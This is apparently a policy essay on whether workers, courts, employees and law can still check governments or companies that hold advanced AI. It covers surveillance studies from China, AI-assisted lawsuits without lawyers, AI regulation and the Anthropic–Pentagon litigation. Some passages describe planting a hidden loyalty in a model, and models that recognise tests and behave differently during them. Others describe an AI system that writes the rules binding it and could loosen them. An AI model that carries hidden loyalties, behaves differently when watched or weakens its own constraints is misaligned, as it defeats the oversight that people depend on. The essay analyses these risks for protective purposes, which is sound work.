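Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the coups they describe would require AI far more capable than any that existed then. It would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and cyberattack, and two of their three scenarios also require governments and armies to have adopted it widely. AI has improved quickly since, most visibly at programming and other computer work. But in late 2026 every army, police force and civil service still depends on people.

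Automation of physical work is further behind. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but they add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. They also estimate that by 2030 one company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI. That 10,000-fold range suggests how uncertain such forecasts are.

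AI would therefore probably replace office staff before soldiers. That would matter even if soldiers remained, because many rights depend on clerks, tax inspectors and prosecutors who can refuse to process something. A ruler also would not have to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

Labor statistics could give some warning about work and taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share of US national income has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be a sign that the economy depends less on people. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement. A similar measure for obedience might count the people who have to cooperate before an unlawful arrest can happen. That number could fall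 from 20 to two even in a country with nearly full employment.

### Who could refuse instead

The staff of AI companies would be like the indispensable 20, at least for a while. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. They had great leverage and used it to restore their boss within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Other contractors took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

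AI companies also have strong reasons to automate their own research, which would speed up their progress. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some of those engineers might have refused to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, or reported the plan. The AI system would plant it unless a law clearly forbade it. The people best placed to refuse might therefore be among the first replaced.

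Chip suppliers are harder to replace and often beyond the reach of the holder's government. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. But suppliers' own governments limit what they can do. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. A supplier's refusal also takes effect slowly, because chips the holder already owns keep running for years. A refusal could stop a government from expanding an automated police force but not from using the one it has.

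AI systems could also refuse illegal orders themselves, if their developers trained them to obey the law ahead of any person. Such a system could be more dependable than a soldier, since it would have no family to threaten and no career to lose. But copies of one system tend to act alike. If 100 soldiers each had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. If 100 copies of an AI system shared a single 5 percent chance of having learned to refuse, that chance would be only 5 percent, because either all of them would refuse or none would. The 99 percent figure is too high for real soldiers, who influence one another, but the contrast would remain.

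Whoever trains an AI system to follow the law also has to decide what the law requires when officials disagree about it. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a government rushes military robots into service, trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders. A holder could also deceive an AI system, for instance by telling it that a court had approved an arrest, and the system might be less able to check than a police officer who reads the news. If the system still refused, the holder could have it retrained, as long as its engineers were willing to do the work or another AI system could do it.

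## Would AI make it easier or harder to organize, monitor and sue?

Workers who could shut down a power grid have leverage only if they can agree to do it before someone stops them. People who want to hold a government or company to its promises also have to find out what it is doing, and often have to sue. AI could make all of this easier, but it could also make it easier to find the people who try. The best evidence on surveillance comes from Chinese police forces, and the best evidence on lawsuits comes from American courts since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. All of this evidence involves weaker AI than a holder of advanced AI would have.

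### Facial recognition after unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched reports of unrest in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, with police contracts for facial recognition software. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

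It is harder to tell whether the facial recognition software worked. Police buy more of it where people protest more, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using weather, such as rain and thunder, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. They checked whether weather that favored protest led to less unrest than elsewhere in places where police already had more of the software.

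One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both the software and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that other local departments bought, which makes it less likely that the results only reflect well-run places having fewer protests.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it narrowly passes or narrowly misses the usual test of statistical significance depending on which local conditions the model adjusts for. The unrest data come from news reports, which Chinese censors influence, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

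A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. That leaves fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order. But the surveillance system still needs people, and Deng, Demes and Chen describe it in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* as a merger of digital technology and grassroots organizations.

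### Arresting a few people instead of facing a crowd

A dictator usually doesn't know who opposes him, because people hide it. He can try to keep everyone content by spending on public services, but this also rewards people who would never have rebelled. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance solves this problem by showing the dictator whom to arrest, so he can spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties as their surveillance systems changed, and found that more surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods. If this is right, people who never protest also lose public services when the police get better at finding those who do.

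Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 20 of whom are organizers. If the police arrest 20 members at random, they will catch 0.4 organizers on average, and the movement will continue with a new grievance. If surveillance lets the police identify organizers correctly four times out of five, 20 arrests will remove 16 of them. Few outsiders will hear about 20 quiet arrests, so the public may never see the clear violation that, in Weingast's theory, people need in order to act together.

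Finding organizers in a whole city is harder. In a city of one million with 200 organizers, a system that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 180 organizers and about 10,000 other people. A government could arrest them all, but then people would have less reason to stay out of politics, because doing so would no longer guarantee their safety. To arrest only the organizers, officers would have to go through about 10,000 files.

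Language models could do much of the reading that surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that widely available models can already classify texts, map social networks and write code, which are all tasks involved in state surveillance. Russia's Oculus project, for example, automatically detects banned content online and helps the authorities monitor people who share it. In 2025 OpenAI closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests, apparently for Chinese security agencies.

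Protesters can use new technology too. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) presents a game-theoretic model in which technology helps the opposition to mobilize and the government to repress it in advance. The paper concludes that such technology may strengthen authoritarian control overall. A model can show only that this is possible, and most of the measurements come from one country. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* calls for more comparative studies.

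### Employers and unions

There is less evidence on employers, and it comes mostly from leaks and job advertisements. Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, scored its American stores on the risk that their staff would unionize, according to documents that Business Insider obtained in 2020. The scores used more than two dozen measures, including employee loyalty, turnover and racial diversity. Later that year Amazon advertised for analysts to track "labor organizing threats", then withdrew the ads and called them an error.

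These cases show that employers try to predict organizing, but they don't show that the predictions have stopped a union. American law already bars employers from spying on union activity. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces that law, proposed treating electronic monitoring more strictly, but her acting successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

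### More lawsuits without lawyers

AI has probably already brought more Americans to court. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, had at least one party without a lawyer. In the 89 main federal districts, the share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Between 2019 and 2025, cases with a self-represented party rose 62 percent, while other cases fell 3 percent.

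*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the national share at 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of complaints through software that detects AI-written text. The share it flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026.

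Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark used to measure the detector's accuracy did not include legal documents. It also suggests that people were driven into court by rising household debt and by the Trump administration's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which left people to sue for themselves. These causes may have contributed, but the share in the 89 districts stayed in its usual range through the recession that began in December 2007. The national share had already jumped to 14.5 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. The retreat could still explain part of the larger rise in 2025.

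Filing a case is much easier than winning one. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) identified complaints in civil rights and related cases whose wording resembled AI output. These complaints contained more legal citations than other self-represented complaints from the same period, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them and 53.6 percent of the others. Their win rate was no better, though only 47 of them had reached a judgment for either side.

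AI may have encouraged people with weak cases to file, so this doesn't prove that it weakened anyone's case. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from apparent first-time filers, compared with 70 percent of the rest. If the win rate stays the same while filings rise, more people will win. But the growth has not come mainly from the poorest plaintiffs, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

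AI tools also produce false information. When Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools in 2024, between 17 and 33 percent of the answers were false or badly sourced. Many people who need a chatbot's help can't check its citations as a lawyer could, and someone who uses AI to translate a legal notice is even less able to spot a mistake. Even so, AI can help people who write in a second language a great deal. One such litigant, a Google engineering manager who is suing with his son, called AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

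### Tools for courts and legal aid

Many people with a good defense never use it. In Los Angeles County in 2023, nearly 92 percent of landlords in eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half of the tenants never filed an answer. A website may not solve this. In an Arizona study, researchers gave tenants a link to a site that explained their case and filled in court forms without AI. The site improved neither attendance nor results, and it made Hispanic tenants more likely to face an eviction order, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*.

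The Stanford team and the Los Angeles court plan to test AI tools for use by the court itself. One tool helps staff find legal errors before the court enters a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who never responded. In a randomized trial on debt cases, reviewers who used the tool were faster and more accurate, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, the tool protects people who never ask for help.

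*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 17 people who work in American public defense, which represents poor defendants. They consistently said AI would be most useful for reviewing the large volumes of digital records in their cases, but cost, confidentiality and poor tools limited their use of it. Groups that document abuses also have large amounts of material to review. The Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of the war in Syria, has worked with software that searches footage for particular munitions.

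### Whether courts could absorb many more claims

Federal courts have kept up so far. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take no longer to resolve than before. But by the second quarter of 2025, these cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87 percent.

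Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and the trial courts have fewer than 700. Colombia could handle hundreds of thousands of tutelas a year because people could take them to almost any judge. If American courts fell behind, they might screen cases more harshly, which would shut out some people with good claims.

Companies can also use AI to file more cases. Georgetown Law points to debt collectors, who already sue in bulk and count on defendants not responding. If both sides file more, courts could become busier without ordinary people becoming better able to enforce their rights.

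AI has also helped individuals more visibly than it has helped the support structure that Epp describes. Groups in that structure choose strong cases and return to court after a ruling to make sure officials obey it, while a first-time filer with a chatbot does neither. Self-represented employment suits rose 49 percent in 2025, according to a law firm quoted in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom 2026). If workers could get help from a chatbot in disputes with managers, some might not join a union, and the union would have fewer members to defend its right to exist. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

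### Who could mobilize people

An organization also has to persuade people to join and to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. Each chatted by text with people who could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

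Small groups could use persuasive chatbots to do the work of canvassers they can't afford. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect the chatbots to help rich campaigns, governments, and the companies that build the models, which can decide what positions their models argue for. Making a small donation in a paid study is very different from going on strike. The effects also fade, so anyone who wants lasting support would have to contact people repeatedly. Unions and churches do this through meetings, but a government or company that runs a popular chatbot could reach far more people every day.

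### The balance in different regimes

Good models are widely available, so governments' biggest advantage is probably data. A state can combine identity photographs, phone records and camera footage, while a protest group has its own files and whatever is public. A group that plans its work on a commercial chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it.

This data advantage matters most in a dictatorship without independent courts, because a well-drafted complaint achieves little if no judge will rule against the government. The Chinese evidence suggests that AI would make organizing harder in such countries. Activists could still use AI to translate testimony and document abuses for audiences abroad.

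The balance looks better for citizens in democracies with working courts, where people can also sue over surveillance. But *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* notes that digital repression is not limited to authoritarian states, and police in a democracy may build a surveillance system that a later government uses against its opponents. Judges' limited time may also reduce how much AI helps people who sue.

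AI could make the most difference in countries between these extremes, where opponents can still register groups and sometimes win in court. Egypt was such a country in the 1990s, when Mubarak's government spent years weakening the groups that brought cases to the constitutional court. A ruler who could quickly identify the few lawyers and donors behind those cases would need to arrest fewer people and might provoke less protest. He also would not have to develop the technology himself. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in a place with recent unrest.

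## Which legal limits on holders of advanced AI have someone able to enforce them?

A group that can gather evidence and afford a lawsuit still needs a rule to sue under. Legislatures have begun to write rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and constitutions already limit what governments may do with such models. The history of constitutional rights suggests five questions to ask about any of these limits:

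1. Is the line clear enough for everyone to see when someone crosses it? South Koreans knew in 2024 that 151 votes would end martial law.
2. Whom does a breach harm, and are they organized? Unions and churches have defended their rights better than isolated prisoners have.
3. Can those people sue cheaply? Colombians can, while the Monroes needed the ACLU.
4. Does a breach cost the decision-maker personally? Compliance was higher where a constitution allowed the dismissal of a leader who violated it.
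5. Could the holder disable the enforcer? Mubarak and Poland's Law and Justice party both did.

Applying these questions to AI is an inference, and nobody has tested how much weight each one deserves.

### Rules for AI companies

The table applies the questions to five instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Limit | Clear line? | Whom a breach harms | Can they sue? | Cost to the decision-maker | Can the company disable the enforcer? |
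|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Clear on paperwork, vague on "systemic risk" | The public, and firms that build on the model | No, but those firms can complain to the EU's AI Office | Fines fall on the company | Not by itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Clear on the deadline for reporting incidents | The public | No, the attorney general sues | Fines fall on the company | Not by itself |
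| Illinois SB 315 | Clearer if auditors publish their findings | The public | An audit alone gives nobody a claim | Depends on who acts on the audit | Partly, if it picks and pays the auditor |
| White House accord | No | The public | No | Embarrassment | It can walk away |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic judged its own case | The public | No | Embarrassment | Anthropic deleted the pledge |

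The EU AI Act has the strongest enforcer. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

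Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would gain $200 million by breaking a rule to release a model a month early. The largest EU fine would be $600 million. If the company saw a one in four chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $150 million, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. The company would expect to lose money only if the chance were above one in three. The largest RAISE Act fine is about $3 million, so even a certain fine would not deter the company. Bad publicity or an EU order to withdraw the model might. An executive whose bonus depends on the release could gain even if the company lost money.

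The public is the least organized of the groups that advanced AI could harm. Someone injured by a dangerous model could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove what the company did and that it caused the harm. Otherwise, people depend on an official who may decline to act. A company cannot dismiss a state attorney general or a European commissioner, but it can ask a friendlier government to pressure them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

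Audits, the approach Illinois takes, could help with the first question because auditors can look inside a company in ways outsiders cannot. Much depends on who hires the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning about $52 million a year from it.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its audits could still produce information that a regulator or a plaintiff might use.

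### A promise that its author could delete

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had at least told the public. It had not been caught breaking the pledge, so it was more like a ruler who removes a term limit before it binds him than a government that deletes a promise it has been breaking. Such a government's constitution moves from sham toward weak.

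Chile's junta could not amend its constitution alone, which is part of why the 1988 plebiscite took place. Anthropic's board could amend its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it to its public mission. No customer, regulator or employee had a right to object. A company that wanted such a pledge to last could write it into a contract with someone who would be worse off if it were removed, or ask a legislature to make it law.

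### The state above a company

A constitution has to bind the strongest body in a country, but a company is subject to a state, whose courts can send officers to collect what the company owes. A company also cannot appoint judges, ban a union or jail a critic. The analogy between companies and governments therefore fails here, because limits on companies don't have to be self-enforcing in the way that limits on governments do.

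However, the state has to be willing and able to act. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) discusses three doubts about this raised by Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission. AI can help companies get around existing rules, for example on tax. Large companies move easily across borders, while the agencies that police them are small, short of money and confined to one country. And many governments buy from these companies, especially for surveillance, so they have their own reasons to keep the details secret.

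Veitch goes further, arguing that autonomous AI is escaping the distinction between legal and illegal altogether, because an algorithm is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. This seems too strong for now, since a court can often hold the company that runs a system responsible without deciding whether the system itself broke a law. The doubt about customers is harder to answer. If a few AI companies supplied most of a government's tax revenue and ran much of its administration, the government might hesitate to fine them, and it might also stop fearing its ordinary taxpayers.

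### Limits on a government

A government that holds advanced AI has no state above it to enforce legal limits. The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so the main legal limits on those uses are constitutional.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable" searches, but people can dispute what is unreasonable in almost every case. People under secret surveillance usually don't know it. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to a surveillance law by Amnesty International and a group of lawyers and journalists, because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Illegal uses of force are somewhat easier to detect, since a shooting leaves a body and often witnesses. But the statute that let the Monroes sue Chicago police officers does not cover federal officers, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has left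 almost no room to sue them for damages under the Constitution itself. In 2024 it also gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The Senate can still remove a president whom the House has impeached, but it has never done so.

A company can try to set its own limits, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over two of them. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 it demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible kinds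 of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, the day Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two separate statutes.

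Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

- In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.
- In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the government's action, which it traced to the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

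The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The D.C. Circuit also held that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that the error was harmless. The dissenting judge thought the statute in the Washington case also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

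On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

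Anthropic did well on two of the five questions. It could afford two lawsuits, and it had a support structure like the one Epp describes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from the ACLU, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. But the people whom the ban on mass surveillance would have protected were not parties and had no contract to enforce. Anthropic could not block a forbidden use or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so someone inside the Pentagon would have had to tell it about a violation.

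The government could also punish the supplier for insisting on a limit. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it may be able to use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions get in its way, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. Those vendors are in the same position as the law firms that settled with Trump.

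### AI employees as a counterpart to unions

Employees can sometimes see a breach that no regulator, customer or court can. They have also begun to act together. On March 13, 2026, four days after Anthropic went to court, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. That July, AI employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

A public letter helps its signers coordinate, since each can see how many colleagues agree. But unlike a union, it doesn't provide money, lawyers or permanent staff. The OpenAI and Google employees signed their brief "in their personal capacities", so no lasting organization backed them.

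The OpenAI employees who forced Sam Altman's return in 2023 risked little, because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Employees who refused to build something dangerous would probably have no such offer and might lose valuable shares. An organization could reduce the risk with a fund for people who lose their jobs, or with pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed.

American labor law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it excludes managers and may not cover objections to the product itself. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks.

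Employees of AI companies would also defend their own interests first, as teachers' unions did during the pandemic. Their shares gain value when the company moves fast, so they may be more willing to fight over layoffs than over safety. They may also be among the first workers AI replaces.

### Law-following AI

Colonel Cho could refuse an unlawful order because the order had to pass through him. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes to keep that kind of refusal when machines replace people. Under the proposal, the law would require AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for order it. The agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer.

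O'Keefe and colleagues start from the fact that the law has always controlled governments and companies through the people who act for them. An official who breaks the law can go to prison, so some officials refuse illegal orders. They use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that lack any such restraint. Making an AI agent's owner pay for the damage afterward works poorly in government, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

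The proposal for law-following AI builds on the old law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that agency law assumes employees keep an independent duty to obey the law, so that an employer can't profit by having someone else do the illegal work.

Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes in ordinary language, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up the relevant law and consult lawyers in hard cases. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any public power. The idea is still at an early stage. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026), a report by 32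 authors, calls law-following AI "plausibly desirable".

Law-following AI would be most useful where the five questions have the worst answers. Victims of secret surveillance can't sue because they don't know about it, but an AI system that refused to carry out the surveillance would prevent the harm without a lawsuit.

### Who interprets the law and who controls retraining

An AI system that follows the law needs a way to decide what the law is when people disagree. If it defers to the government's lawyers, it offers little protection. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding was not torture, and a system that deferred to them would have complied. If it defers to courts, it protects people only as well as the courts do. In Poland it would first have to decide whether the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings counted. The Anthropic dispute is easier because the two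 rulings concern different statutes, but a rehearing could change the answer.

Designers could have the system refuse only clear violations, such as an order to fire on a crowd of peaceful protesters. But it would then allow most disputed cases, in which a government stretches a vague power a little further each time.

Whoever controls a model's training can train its refusals out. A government could demand a version without them or buy from a company that never put them in. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may even help it do so. The majority accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not change the model after delivery, and that this counted as a risk. It cited the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe. A government lawyer could make the same argument about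 a model that refuses orders it classifies as illegal. Anthropic's supporters could answer that the Pentagon asked only for "all lawful uses", and that a model that refused only illegal orders would still allow those.

A requirement that governments use law-following AI is another limit on the government that holds the AI, and someone has to enforce it. An inspector would need access to the model as the government actually runs it, the right to publish his findings, and protection from dismissal by the officials he inspects.

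### Laws written for people

Even an AI system that sincerely obeyed the law would be obeying rules made for humans. Criminal liability often depends on what someone intended, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how legislators could either redefine such ideas for machines or ban machines from doing anything that would be a crime if a human did it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already contain wording of the second kind, covering murder, assault, extortion and theft.

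Both would miss some harms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, warns that actions harmless when a person takes them can do damage at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many sophisticated agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation.

Punishment may not work on AI either. A court could in theory order someone to shut down or modify a system that broke the law, but Kolt doubts that companies will build in penalties that could cost them money, that anyone could switch off a system more capable than its operators, or that the threat of punishment would deter the system. He would prefer systems that accept the law as a duty, though he concedes that nobody knows how to build them reliably. Testing them is difficult because models often recognize a test and behave differently during it. When he wrote, the document that Anthropic uses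 to shape Claude's behavior did not include legal compliance among its absolute rules, and he suggests that legislators could require it.

AI systems are also beginning to help write laws and other rules. A Brazilian city passed an ordinance that ChatGPT drafted, and Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the document that governs Claude. Kolt points out that an AI system with influence over the rules that bind it could loosen them.

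He also warns about perfect enforcement. Police have always overlooked most minor offenses, which leaves room for civil disobedience. If AI detected and punished every infraction, people who wanted to challenge an unjust law might face penalties before a court could hear them. Law-following AI would not prevent this, because the penalties would be legal. In Hong Kong in 2021, a law-following AI would have had to help enforce the national security law against union leaders, unless its designers had ranked the Basic Law's guarantee of unions above that law.
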